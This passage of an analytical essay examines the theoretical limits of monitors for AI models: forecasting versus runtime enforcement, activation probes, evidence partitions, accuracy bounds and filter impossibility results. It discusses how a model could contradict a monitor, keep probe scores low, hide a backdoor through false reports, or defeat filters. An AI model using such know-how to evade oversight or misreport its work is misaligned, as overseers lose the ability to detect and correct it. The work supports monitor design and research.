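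Gijsbers's point holds for activation monitors. A monitor is a program, so a model with a copy might work out its hidden verdicts and contradict them. But Turing's proof assumes unlimited time and memory to run a program. A physical model might be able to run the copy under that assumption but still be too slow to use it before acting. Gijsbers's diagnosis therefore doesn't answer Lewis and Richardson's objection for a model with a deadline.

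### Putting a deadline on both sides

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a version of Turing's argument for machines with deadlines. It goes back to *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965). The blog Computational Complexity (2015) credits that paper with the first formal measure of time as a function of problem size.

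Their result, now called the time hierarchy theorem, is that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Let n be the length of the input and f(n) any ordinary time limit, such as n². Then there is a yes-or-no problem that some machine can solve in time proportional to f(n) log f(n), but that no machine can solve in time that grows more slowly than f(n). The extra factor, log f(n), comes from simulating another machine while counting its steps.

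In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same reasoning to decisions. Every possible decider has a deadline T, and silence at the deadline counts as a "no". If some method could forecast every decider's answer to every question within time T, we could build a decider that uses the method to forecast its own answer and then gives the opposite, as in the halting proof. This decider would also meet the deadline, apart from one extra step to reverse the answer, which Lloyd ignores. The method would therefore have to forecast this decider's answer correctly, which it cannot do.

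With more time, the forecast is easy. The forecaster runs the decider until its deadline and reads off the answer.

Suppose a forecaster takes 1,000 steps to reach any verdict. A program that can run for 1,100 steps can run the forecaster on itself, use the remaining 100 steps for bookkeeping, and do the opposite of what the forecaster predicts. A program that has to act within 900 steps cannot do this by running the forecaster. Suppose the developer then builds a new forecaster that can run for 20,000 steps and needs ten steps to simulate one step of another program. It can simulate the entire run of the 1,100-step program in 11,000 steps and determine what that program does. A program that can run for 25,000 steps could contradict the new forecaster.

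The side with more computing power therefore has the advantage, after allowing for the computation that simulation requires. If a program can run for only a known length of time before acting, a developer with enough computing power can forecast its behaviour perfectly. But some programs have no such limit, so no finite amount of computing power is enough for a monitor to forecast, for every program, whether it will *ever* misbehave.

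For some uses of language models, a developer can use the larger budget. A chatbot's answer to a single prompt depends only on the prompt, the weights and the random seed. The developer can generate the whole answer and inspect it before sending it to the user. This predicts the model's output perfectly, but someone still has to judge whether the text is harmful, and the user has to wait. Doing the same for an agent that browses the web is harder, because an exact rehearsal would need every page the agent will read.

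A forecast can also be perfect but arrive too late. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scanning a cook's brain and apartment in the evening and simulating both to find out what he will make for breakfast. The simulation might not finish until after he has eaten, so they lock the computer in a safe to show that nothing that morning affected the result. They argue that the delay doesn't affect whether the cook has free will. But a monitor's verdict that arrives after the act cannot prevent it, though it may help an investigation.

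### When a cheap forecast is enough

Lloyd's theorem shows that a general method of forecasting must *sometimes* take longer than the decider it forecasts. Lloyd also says in the same paper that anyone who wants to know a decision has to put in at least as much effort as the decider, but the theorem does not support this much stronger claim.

One of Lloyd's own stories is a counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu for a long time and always order the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt free until the moment he chose, but his wife knew all along what he would order, without having to simulate his brain. In the same way, a monitor that uses little compute can be right about a particular model even though it would be wrong about some other program.

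Krumm and Müller suspect that such shortcuts are uncommon. They conjecture that a universal computer, which can reproduce the output of any program, has to simulate most programs almost step by step, no matter how long it takes. They tried several ways of making the conjecture precise but could not settle it. Even if true, the conjecture is about exact outputs, and a monitor only has to predict whether an output is dangerous. Gao's probes ranked unsafe attempts above safe ones most of the time, which shows that a small calculation can help predict what an agent will do when the agent isn't trying to contradict the prediction.

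### Probes and the budget of the model they read

Probes do far less computation than the models they monitor. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion operations per token, by the usual rule of thumb of two operations per weight. If each of its layers produces 8,000 numbers per token, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. The model therefore does nearly nine million times as much computation per token as the probe.

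The difference grows when the probe has to predict further ahead. If the probe reads an activation just after the prompt and the bad act comes 500 tokens later, the model performs about 70 trillion operations in between. That is more than four billion times the number needed to compute the probe's score.

These totals don't show that the model can compute the score, since even a model that has the probe's weights may be unable to apply them to its own activations. But a lack of computation wouldn't stop it. The timing reply is therefore strongest for monitors that do a lot of computation and weakest for probes, which developers like because they do so little. A probe would need about as much computation as the model to win by forecasting it, and would then lose its main advantage.

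The comparison leaves out the probe's advantage of reusing the model's own computation. A forecaster that started from the prompt alone would have to repeat that computation or find a shortcut. If Krumm and Müller are right that shortcuts are rare, reusing it saves a lot of work.

Saving computation is useful only if the activation already contains evidence of the act. A model that reads a document now and decides what to do 500 tokens later may not have decided yet when the probe takes its reading. Frequent readings shorten this gap, and each takes so little computation that a developer can apply the probe to every token.

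Even then, the model performs far more operations than the probe. If the probe reads layer 60 of 80, the remaining 20 layers perform roughly 35 billion operations before the model produces its next token, still about two million times as many as the probe needs to compute its score. The defence of probes therefore has to be that the bad act itself requires computation the probe can recognise, rather than that the model lacks the time to work out the verdict. If a model correctly works out that the probe has raised no alarm so far and then begins to write the code for a cyberattack, the probe also reads the new activations that produce the code.

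## The reply that a monitor can watch instead of forecast

A forecasting monitor has to return its verdict before the program c acts, so c can do the opposite of what the monitor predicts. A runtime monitor intervenes only when a listed event is about to occur, so it doesn't have to predict what c will ever do. Computer scientists have worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce, and having a copy of the monitor doesn't help a program break them. But the rules can only cover events that the monitor observes, which may not include harm.

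### A test of one branch

In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (2004), Bergstra and Ponse trace the contradiction in Cohen's argument about virus detectors to the question the detector has to answer. They describe a program as a series of actions with forks. At each fork, the program runs a test and takes the left branch if the reply is "true" and the right branch if it is "false". Some actions count as security hazards.

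Their first tool is a forecaster that must return "true" if the left branch contains a hazard and "false" if the right branch contains none. Consider a program whose left branch stops at once and whose right branch commits a hazard. If the tool returns "true", the program takes the left branch and stops without a hazard. If it returns "false", the program takes the right branch and commits the hazard. Either answer is wrong, so the tool cannot exist. Cohen's virus, translated into this notation, reduces to the same program.

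The problem is that "true" describes the left branch and "false" describes the right one. Bergstra and Ponse first tried adding a third reply, "meaningless", and allowing "false" only when neither branch contains a hazard. This makes the tool consistent, but it replies "meaningless" to the troublesome program, so it still gives no forecast.

Their second tool instead examines only the left branch. If that branch is secure, the tool replies "ok" and the program takes it. Otherwise, the tool replies "not ok" and the program falls back on the right branch.

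| Left branch | Right branch | Reply | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | hazard | ok | stops |
| hazard | stop | not ok | stops |
| hazard | hazard | not ok | commits the hazard |

The program in the first row, which defeated the forecaster, is now harmless. To prove "ok" wrong, a program would have to commit a hazard in the left branch, but then the correct reply would have been "not ok". It can't prove "not ok" wrong by behaving well afterwards, because that reply is only about the left branch, which the program didn't take.

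In the third row, the reply is correct but the hazard still happens, because the tool never examined the fallback. The developer therefore has to supply a fallback known to be safe, such as stopping.

Bergstra and Ponse suggest doing the test by trial. The system sets the current program aside and runs the left branch in its place. If the branch reaches a hazard, the system goes back and takes the right branch. If the branch finishes or contacts an outside device first, the system commits to it. An "ok" therefore covers the program only up to its first outside contact, because the tool has no control over what comes back. For an AI agent, that contact might be its first request to a website.

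### Why the test works, and when it fails again

The second tool is possible for what Bergstra and Ponse call regular behaviours, which have a finite number of states. In each state the program either ends or performs an action, and the reply to that action determines which of two states comes next. To test such a program, we can follow every possible transition from the starting state and record the states we reach. We never need to explore a state twice, so if the program has n states, the search ends after exploring at most n.

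In one of their examples, a program has two states. In the first, it performs a harmless action and then either stays there or moves to the second, where it commits a hazard. The test rejects a branch if *any* path through it leads to a hazard. The search reaches the second state, so the reply is "not ok", even though a run might stay in the first state forever.

The test remains decidable if the program also has a stack, a memory in which it can reach only the most recent item. Bergstra and Ponse use a variant of the halting argument to prove that the test becomes undecidable if the program has the unlimited tape of a Turing machine. Real computers have finite memory, so the test is decidable in principle for the programs they run, but as with the halting problem, an exhaustive search would usually take far too long.

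The result also depends on treating an endless loop as harmless. Suppose running forever counts as a hazard, and let P be a program that runs itself again if the tool returns "ok" for P, and stops otherwise. If the tool returns "ok", P restarts, consults the tool again and never finishes, so "ok" is wrong. If the tool returns "not ok", P stops at once, so "not ok" is wrong too, and we have the contradiction again. If endless loops are harmless, "ok" is correct for P, because P loops without doing damage.

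A forbidden file deletion happens at a particular step, where a system can catch it. Running forever doesn't happen at any particular step.

### What a runtime monitor can enforce

This difference is central to the theory of enforcement in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which covers monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor observes only the current run, so the rule has to apply to each run separately. The monitor also can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, since the program might stop before then. And any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called *safety properties*, and they require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

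One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program reads a file, and from then on it stops the program if the program tries to send a message.

In contrast, no such monitor can guarantee that every customer who pays will eventually be served. A customer who hasn't been served yet may still be served later, so no finite record can prove a violation. After a seller takes payment, the monitor can block every action except serving the customer, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

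Rules about information leaks fail for another reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output in other runs, with a different secret.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares these monitors with two alternatives. One is static analysis, which accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A static analysis has to give a correct answer in finite time for every program, so the rules it can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. For example, "the program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because we can simulate the program for 100 steps on every input it could read in that time, but "the program eventually stops" is undecidable.

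Their main example of what a monitor adds is a rule protecting the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. In their model, the boot sector is cells 0 to 511 of the program's memory, and the program must never write to any of them. Predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever write to those cells is as hard as the halting problem. A monitor can still enforce the rule by checking each step before it runs and stopping the program if that step would write to one of them.

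The monitor does this without solving the undecidable problem. It ensures only that the program doesn't do the bad act B in this run. Even after a million harmless steps, it hasn't shown that the program would never do B. If B is writing to the boot sector, c can run a copy of the monitor for any length of time, but the monitor will still stop c at the write.

The other alternative is program rewriting, in which a tool changes the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues require the new program to obey the rule and, if the original already obeyed it, to behave equivalently to the original. A rewriter can enforce the boot-sector rule by inserting a check before every step, which in effect builds the monitor into the program.

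Rewriting can also enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. Checking this would mean comparing the program's behaviour with and without the file. A monitor that ran both versions side by side might have to wait indefinitely for one to catch up, because equivalent runs need not match step for step. A rewriter can instead change the program so that every directory listing it receives leaves out the secret file. The program then can't react to the file, and its behaviour doesn't change if it would have ignored the file anyway.

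| Rule | Static analysis | Runtime monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 100 steps | yes | yes | yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | no | yes | yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file were absent | no | no | yes |
| Stops on at least one input | no | no | no |

The secret-file rule works because the rewriter never has to determine whether the original program would have broken it. A developer can do the same with an AI agent by removing the secret from the agent's file search results, so that nobody has to predict what the agent would have done with it.

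### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

Not every safety property is enforceable, because a monitor can't stop some events. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates *controllable* events, which the monitor can block, from *only observable* ones, such as the passage of time.

Their two example rules look similar, but the monitor can enforce only the first. That rule forbids logging in for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can block logins until enough time has passed. The second rule requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. If three units pass without a delivery, the system has not yet broken the rule, but the next tick of the clock breaks it, and the monitor can't block a tick. Stopping the system earlier would also stop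 systems that were about to deliver on time.

Basin and colleagues prove that a rule is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions. Every violation must result from an event the monitor can block, a program must be able to decide whether the record so far complies, and a system that has done nothing must count as compliant.

A monitor can also detect a violation too late. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back by force. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses it again, a monitor can detect the violation, but two programs already have the resource. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to forecast, at the time of the signal, whether the first program would ever use the resource again.

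Holding actions back gives a monitor more time. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions, let the program continue as if they had taken effect, and perform them only once the whole sequence is acceptable. Such a monitor can enforce every safety property (apart from a rule that forbids everything) and some other rules. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 similarly holds text back for a second check.

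This doesn't work for an action whose result the program needs before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. A monitor can't pretend to send it and then see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that use tools. A monitor that could hold back payments could enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, but a monitor that has to allow or block each payment immediately couldn't, because it can't undo a payment if no confirmation comes.

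### The threshold as an event

We can apply this theory to a probe that scores every token. Computing each score takes a small, fixed number of operations, so the monitor can always determine whether the score has crossed the threshold τ.

The system can observe the score crossing τ but can't prevent it, because the model has already computed the activation by the time the probe scores it. But the system can control whether it releases more text, so it can enforce the rule "no text is released after the score crosses τ", though not "the score never crosses τ". The crossing corresponds to the failure in Basin and colleagues' first example, and releasing text corresponds to logging in. Kramár and colleagues describe a system like this, where a score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard instead of further text.

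Even if a model contained the probe's weights, the value of τ and a complete description of the release system, the rule would still hold in every run. The model might use this information to keep its score low, but it could not get text released after a high score. It also could not contradict the monitor's prediction, because the monitor doesn't make one.

This guarantee depends on the software that runs the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library that can run probes on live models in two ways. An inline probe runs as part of text generation and can stop it. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation without slowing it down, but can only observe. Even with an inline probe, Khatri warns developers using vLLM, a system for serving many users at once, to expect at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm, and a few under heavy load. If the system shows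 those tokens to the user or acts on them immediately, it hasn't enforced the rule exactly.

The library also lets developers set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether generation continues or stops when the probe misses it. If generation continues, the rule fails whenever a probe that would have raised the alarm runs out of time. If it stops, a slow probe causes interruptions but lets no unchecked text through. A forecaster that must be right about every program doesn't have this option, because treating a missing answer as an alarm would sometimes produce a false alarm.

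Schneider adds two conditions for any such monitor. The monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor must receive a correct and complete record of the relevant events. A probe outside the model can meet the first condition if the model cannot change the probe's weights or the release software. It can meet the second for the event "the score crossed τ" by reading the activation at every token.

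### From the threshold to harm

Developers want to prevent harm, and the score is a stand-in for it. Under Schneider's theory, enforcing a rule about the score is enough exactly when that rule implies the rule against harm, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it. If every harmful answer pushes the score above τ before the harmful part is released, stopping at τ prevents every harmful answer, though it also stops some harmless ones. But if even one harmful answer keeps the score below τ throughout, the monitor can enforce its rule perfectly and still miss that answer.

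This gap doesn't arise with the boot sector, because the forbidden event is the write itself, and in Hamlen and colleagues' model a program can't write to a cell without producing the corresponding event. There is no similar guarantee that harmful text from a language model will come with a high probe score. That link comes from training the probe on labelled examples, and it may not hold for an answer unlike them.

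The labels can also be a stand-in. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that score a conversation as the model writes. The training labels mark whether the *whole* exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give a score before the exchange is complete, so the score is still partly a forecast. The system averages scores partly because one token with a misleadingly high activation could otherwise flag an entire harmless answer. Averaging changes the event that the system acts on, and therefore changes when that event occurs without harm or harm occurs without it.

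Software engineers had a similar problem before language models. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In ordinary software, an engineer can search the code for ways the definition doesn't cover. Harmful acts by an AI agent are harder to list, though some, such as deleting a log or transferring money, have clear counterparts in software.

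Ray illustrates this distinction with an assistant that handles email and payments. Software can check exactly whether the day's transfers to one recipient exceed a limit. But checking whether an email contains personal information requires a judgment about meaning, and any classifier that makes that judgment will sometimes be wrong. Ray proves that a monitor can enforce rules exactly only relative to the facts it receives. If a classifier supplies those facts, the monitor will act on the classifier's mistakes.

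Ray also shows that, for a single decision based on fixed information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. Combining several classifiers that use the same information can't lower that minimum. Error rates are harder to establish over a longer task, because an agent may respond to a blocked action by trying something else. Tests run without the monitor may therefore give misleading rates for an agent that works under it.

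"The model intends harm" is further from an observable event than either of Ray's examples. No layer produces a number that is intent by definition, the way a memory write is an observable event by definition. A developer can train a probe on examples of deception or sabotage and enforce a threshold on its score, but this only enforces a limit on the score. To guarantee that the threshold also catches harmful intent, the developer would have to show that the score crosses it whenever the model intends harm, on every input the model might receive. That again requires a forecast, but the undecidability results don't rule out such a forecast for one fixed model.

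Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a monitor may fail to enforce a rule. It may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no other monitor restricted to the same events would succeed. Or it may observe enough but lack the computing power to work out that a violation is coming, and a more powerful monitor might then succeed.

A probe can miss harm because a harmful and a harmless case produce the same activation. Extra computing power won't separate them, so the developer needs another source of evidence. A probe can also miss harm when the activations differ but a weighted sum can't separate them. In that case, a larger classifier reading the same layer might.

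## The case that missing information and computing power set the limit

On the third view, a monitor fails because its evidence doesn't distinguish a bad act from a harmless one, or because it lacks the computing power to use the evidence it has. Either can happen even if the model knows nothing about the monitor.

On this view, the contradicting program c is a case of too little computing power. Its text determines what it will do, but the monitor D can't finish working that out. Self-reference is then only one of many ways to exceed a monitor's computing power.

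### Four states and a probe

Mahran's theory describes an observer by its *partition*, the way it divides all possible states into cells. One partition is finer than another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other. Mahran gives the example of a judge who reads only the final answer to a problem and so cannot tell a sound solution from a flawed one that reaches the same answer.

A similar example involves an AI agent that writes code for either a web page or a payment system. The agent either works honestly or adds a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, so there are four possible states. Suppose honest payment code uses an encryption library and an honest web page doesn't, while a backdoored web page uses one and backdoored payment code doesn't.

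| State (invented) | Probe reading | Log of library use |
|---|---|---|
| Honest web page | web | not used |
| Web page with a backdoor | web | used |
| Honest payment code | payments | used |
| Payment code with a backdoor | payments | not used |

The developer wanted a probe that detects backdoors, but most of the backdoors in the training examples were in payment code, so the probe learned to recognise payment code instead. It sorts states into two cells, each containing one honest state and one backdoored state.

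The developer has only four possible rules for turning this reading into a verdict: always raise the alarm, never raise it, raise it only for payments, or raise it only for web pages. Each is wrong about exactly two of the four states. Further computation on the reading can't reduce these errors, because both states in a cell produce the same reading. The agent doesn't have to do anything to cause them.

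A threshold merges states too, because it reduces all scores to two verdicts. A developer who keeps the scores can therefore distinguish more states than one who keeps only the alarms.

### Why a probe can't show that a distinction is absent

If a probe gives two inputs different readings, their activations must differ, so the layer distinguishes them. Their activations may also differ when the readings are the same, as (3, 1) and (4, 3) did in the earlier numerical example.

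Mahran concludes that a probe can establish that a model draws a distinction, but can rule one out only if the probe keeps all the information in the activation it reads. Even then, it rules out the distinction only at that layer. A linear probe reduces thousands of numbers to one, so it loses a great deal of information. If a developer's probe finds no sign of deception, the model may still represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. A better probe may find more distinctions, but a negative result from it has the same weakness.

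Positive results can also mislead, because different readings for two inputs show that the layer distinguishes them, but not that it distinguishes them by whether they are safe or dangerous. The probe in the table perfectly separates honest web pages from backdoored payment code, but not because it detects the backdoor.

A monitor can't reveal its own blind spots either, because its output is the same for both states in a cell. The developer needs another source of information that distinguishes the two states, such as a test case with a known answer. That source also has cells, and checking it would take a source with still finer cells. Mahran points out that with finitely many states this chain of checks must end, but nothing has certified the last evaluator. Gumbau Mezquita's tower of supervisors has a similar gap at the top. That argument depended on supervisors that rewrite themselves,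 while this one applies to a frozen probe.

### When a second monitor helps

When a developer uses several monitors, two states remain indistinguishable only if every monitor gives them the same reading. Mahran calls the resulting partition of states the *join*. Adding a monitor makes the join finer exactly when the new monitor distinguishes two states that none of the existing monitors can.

The library log in the table is as bad at finding backdoors as the probe, since "used" and "not used" each cover one honest state and one backdoored state. But the two readings together identify all four states. For example, if the probe reads "web" and the log reads "used", the web page has a backdoor. Two monitors that are useless alone can therefore catch every backdoor without false alarms if the developer checks the combination of their readings. Raising the alarm whenever the probe reads "payments"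 or the log reads "used" would not work as well, because it would also flag honest payment code.

In contrast, a hundred copies of the same probe have the same join as one copy. Mahran applies this to juries of AI judges. Asking one judge many times adds no new distinctions, though averaging its votes may reduce random error, which the theory doesn't model. Different judges may also add less than expected. Mahran cites a finding by Goel and colleagues that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

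### What a model can hide through one channel

Some of a developer's evidence may come from the monitored model itself. A *controlled channel* is a source of evidence whose reading the model can set as it chooses, such as its written report on its work. Suppose the developer compares this report with records the model can't change, and accepts the report only if a single state would produce both the report and the records.

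An agent that has put a backdoor in the web page has an incentive to report that its work was honest. How much it can misreport without being caught depends on the evidence besides its report.

| Evidence the agent can't change | False report of honest work that passes |
|---|---|
| Record of the assigned task | "honest web page" |
| Log of library use | "honest payment code" |
| Both | none |

The agent can't credibly claim to be writing payment code, because the task record contradicts that, or an honest web page, because the log shows it used the library and an honest page wouldn't. It would therefore have to lie about its task as well.

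Mahran proves the general rule, called the redundancy bound. A model in one state can make the developer believe it is in another if and only if the two states produce the same readings on every channel the model doesn't control and different readings on the channel it does control.

The bound holds only under two conditions. First, the developer must check the channels against each other, since otherwise even a report that contradicts the task record would pass. Second, the other channels must keep giving true readings whatever the model does to the one it controls. The second condition may fail for a model's written reasoning, because the same computation produces the reasoning and the answer. A model that alters its reasoning to hide something may also change its answer, which can either expose the concealment or help it.

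Mahran concludes that developers should add a channel the model can't influence instead of doing deeper analysis of one it controls. A log the model can't write to is an independent channel, but the model's explanation of itself in the same text isn't. A probe is independent only to the extent that the model can't shape the activations the probe reads, so its value here depends on how well models control their activations.

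### The best accuracy that noisy evidence allows

In Mahran's theory, a monitor either separates two states or merges them. Real evidence is usually noisier, since honest and dangerous runs can produce the same readings at different rates. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the best accuracy any monitor can reach in that case.

The measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad runs flagged and the share of honest runs passed. A monitor that ignores its evidence scores one half. Let P₀ be the distribution of readings in honest runs and P₁ the distribution in bad runs. The *total variation distance* between them, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of readings. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound is

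balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

To prove the bound, let A be the set of readings that the monitor passes. Its balanced accuracy is ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)], which equals ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)]. By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) can't exceed the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. A monitor reaches the bound by passing exactly the readings that are more likely in honest runs.

Suppose a monitor's reading is low, medium or high.

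| Reading | Honest runs | Bad runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| high | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a finite list of readings, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here 0.2. The best balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6. The monitor reaches it by flagging medium and high readings, which catches 50% of bad runs and passes 70% of honest ones. Flagging only high readings catches 20% of bad runs and passes 90% of honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.55.

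An accuracy of 0.6 would be poor in practice. In a million runs with a thousand bad ones, the best rule catches 500 bad runs and flags 299,700 honest ones. A more intelligent monitor couldn't do better with the same readings, even if the model didn't know about the monitor.

More evidence raises the bound, sometimes slowly. A second independent reading with the same probabilities increases the distance from 0.2 to 0.24 and the best accuracy from 0.6 to 0.62. Xu also considers a monitor that can rerun a system to find out whether its answers depend on something they shouldn't. If the two distributions of answers are a distance ε apart, the number of runs needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the distance quadruples the number of runs.

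Xu states the bound for monitors that read a single transcript. The proof requires only that the verdict depend on what the monitor reads, so the bound also holds for monitors that read activations.

### Unused evidence

A monitor may also score below its own bound. Xu divides the gap between a monitor's balanced accuracy and 1 into three parts. In the example above, suppose the monitor's design lets it flag at most one of the three readings, and its threshold is set so badly that it never flags anything. Its balanced accuracy is then 0.5.

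| Source of the shortfall | Size |
|---|---|
| Honest and bad runs produce overlapping readings | 0.40 |
| The design can flag only one reading | 0.05 |
| The threshold is badly set | 0.05 |

In a linear probe, the design costs accuracy when no weighted sum can express the distinction.

Xu tested how much of the available evidence language models use when they act as monitors. In the experiment, a customer asks an assistant for one of their own details, such as a delivery address, and the monitor has to decide whether the assistant gave another customer's detail instead. Xu could set the total variation distance exactly. At distance 0, the leaked detail is as plausible as the right one. At distance 1, it is of the wrong type, such as a blood type given as a delivery address.

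Nine models scored about one half at distance 0, which is the best any model can do. At distance 1, a 20-line program that checks the type of value scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of these models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference at distance 0. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 but nothing newer, so current models may do better at distance 1.

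More evidence did help there. The monitors averaged 90.0% when the system ran the request again with the other customer's data changed and they had a rule for comparing the two answers. Monitors that only imagined a second run and applied the same rule averaged 50.4%. But Xu adds that a system aware of such a test could behave well during it, so the method can certify particular runs but not what the system is disposed to do.

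### Filters that can't afford the computation

Evidence can also be present but too hard to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters outside a language model. A prompt filter blocks dangerous requests before the model receives them, and an output filter blocks dangerous answers. Both must let ordinary traffic through.

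Their theorems rest on standard assumptions from cryptography, including that *time-lock puzzles* and *one-way functions* exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set amount of computation that extra processors in parallel can't speed up much. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Public-key encryption* lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can read it. A *polynomial-time* filter is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual definition of a feasible computation.

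| Type of filter | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | time-lock puzzles | all that run much faster than the model |
| Prompt filter, where the attacker and the model share a secret key | one-way functions | all polynomial-time filters without the key |
| Prompt filter, where the model has a public key | public-key encryption | all polynomial-time filters, even with the public key |
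| Output filter | time-lock puzzles | all polynomial-time filters, even ones that run longer than the model |

Ball and colleagues prove that, for each type of prompt filter, there is a model with harmful prompts that no filter of that type can reliably tell from innocent ones, as long as innocent prompts are varied enough. In their theorem about output filters, they also choose the standard of harm, which neither the model nor the filter can consult. The theorem therefore shows that output filters can fail when harm is very hard to judge, but it does not show that they fail when harm is easy to recognise.

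The prompts contain enough information to tell the two kinds apart, since the model responds differently to each. A prompt filter with enough computing power to run the model could therefore separate them. In Xu's terms, the total variation distance is close to 1, but a filter with limited computing power can't be right much more than half the time.

These theorems don't use self-reference. The model never works out the filter's verdict and doesn't need a copy of the filter. The theorems are also stronger than the argument about c, which shows only that for each filter some model defeats it. Here a single model defeats *every* filter within the stated limits, so a developer gains nothing by switching to another filter within those limits.

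Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways, but they reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking flaws lead to real attacks. They cite a weakness in Ethereum contracts that an attacker used in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. This history is a reason to take the theorems seriously, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce models like the ones in the proofs.

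The theorems don't cover activation monitors. They apply to filters that can query the model during training but don't have full access to its weights and architecture once in use. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's internals.

The proofs depend on the filter having no access to the model's internals. A fast prompt filter fails because it can't do the computation that the model does, but a probe can read the results of that computation without repeating it. The filters in the theorem about shared keys fail because they lack a secret that the model contains, which full access to the model would reveal. An activation monitor could still fail, because a probe is a very simple program and may not detect what the activations contain. But any impossibility theorem for activation monitors would need a different proof.

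### When activations tell a monitor more than the transcript

Gao's ideal observer, which could do at least as well as any probe, had the model's weights and the whole input. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) works out what changes when the observer doesn't know the weights.

Let Y be the fact that the monitor wants to establish, T the transcript so far, H all the activations computed from it and θ the model's weights. The mutual information I(Y; H) measures how much H reduces uncertainty about Y. For a monitor that knows the weights,

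I(Y; H | θ) = I(Y; T | θ),

because it could compute the activations from the transcript and recover the transcript from the activations. A monitor that doesn't know the weights can learn more from H than from T, because activations also carry information about the weights.

Suppose two versions of a model have written the same harmless text so far, but one was trained to sabotage certain projects. A monitor that reads only this text can't do better than chance at telling them apart. Their weights differ, so their activations may differ too, and a monitor that reads the activations could do much better. The developer has the weights, but nobody can simply read a tendency to sabotage from billions of numbers. The equation is about information, not computing power, and a monitor with limited computing power may find a fact much easier to extract from activations than from a transcript and weights.

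If the transcript alone settles the fact, activations can't add any information, and a single activation may have lost some. Denamganaï tested this with *natural language autoencoders*, in which one model writes an English explanation of an activation and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. The monitors had to pick the true description of a conversation from a list in which the other descriptions had one or two altered claims. Denamganaï set a baseline by giving the monitors evidence from the wrong conversation, and scored each monitor by how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score it closed with evidence from the right one.

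A language model that read the transcript closed 99.7% of this gap. The same language model closed 12% when it read explanations of activations from Qwen2.5-7B and 26% with those from Gemma-3-12B. A linear method applied directly to Qwen's activations closed 17%.

A further experiment concerned a fact about the model's own processing. The two models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts look alike in both cases, since the hint names a letter and the model answers with that letter. Denamganaï told the cases apart by running each question again without the hint.

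Given one general-knowledge question where the hint changed the answer and one where it didn't, a linear probe ranked the first higher 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. Some of this performance could come from information about the correct answers, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to wrong options. But the probe still reached 84% on a small sample of questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint, where such information doesn't help. Monitors that read the English explanations closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score, and none of the explanations mentioned a hint.

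The transcript alone therefore didn't settle the matter, but a simple probe could find evidence in the activations that a fluent explanation left out. Rerunning the model without the hint also revealed this information, but that takes another run for every question, while a probe needs only the original run. Both models are small, and the experiment covers only one kind of fact, which is easy to check. A model's plans or intentions have no such check, so it would be harder to confirm that a probe had found them.

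### What knowledge of the monitor adds

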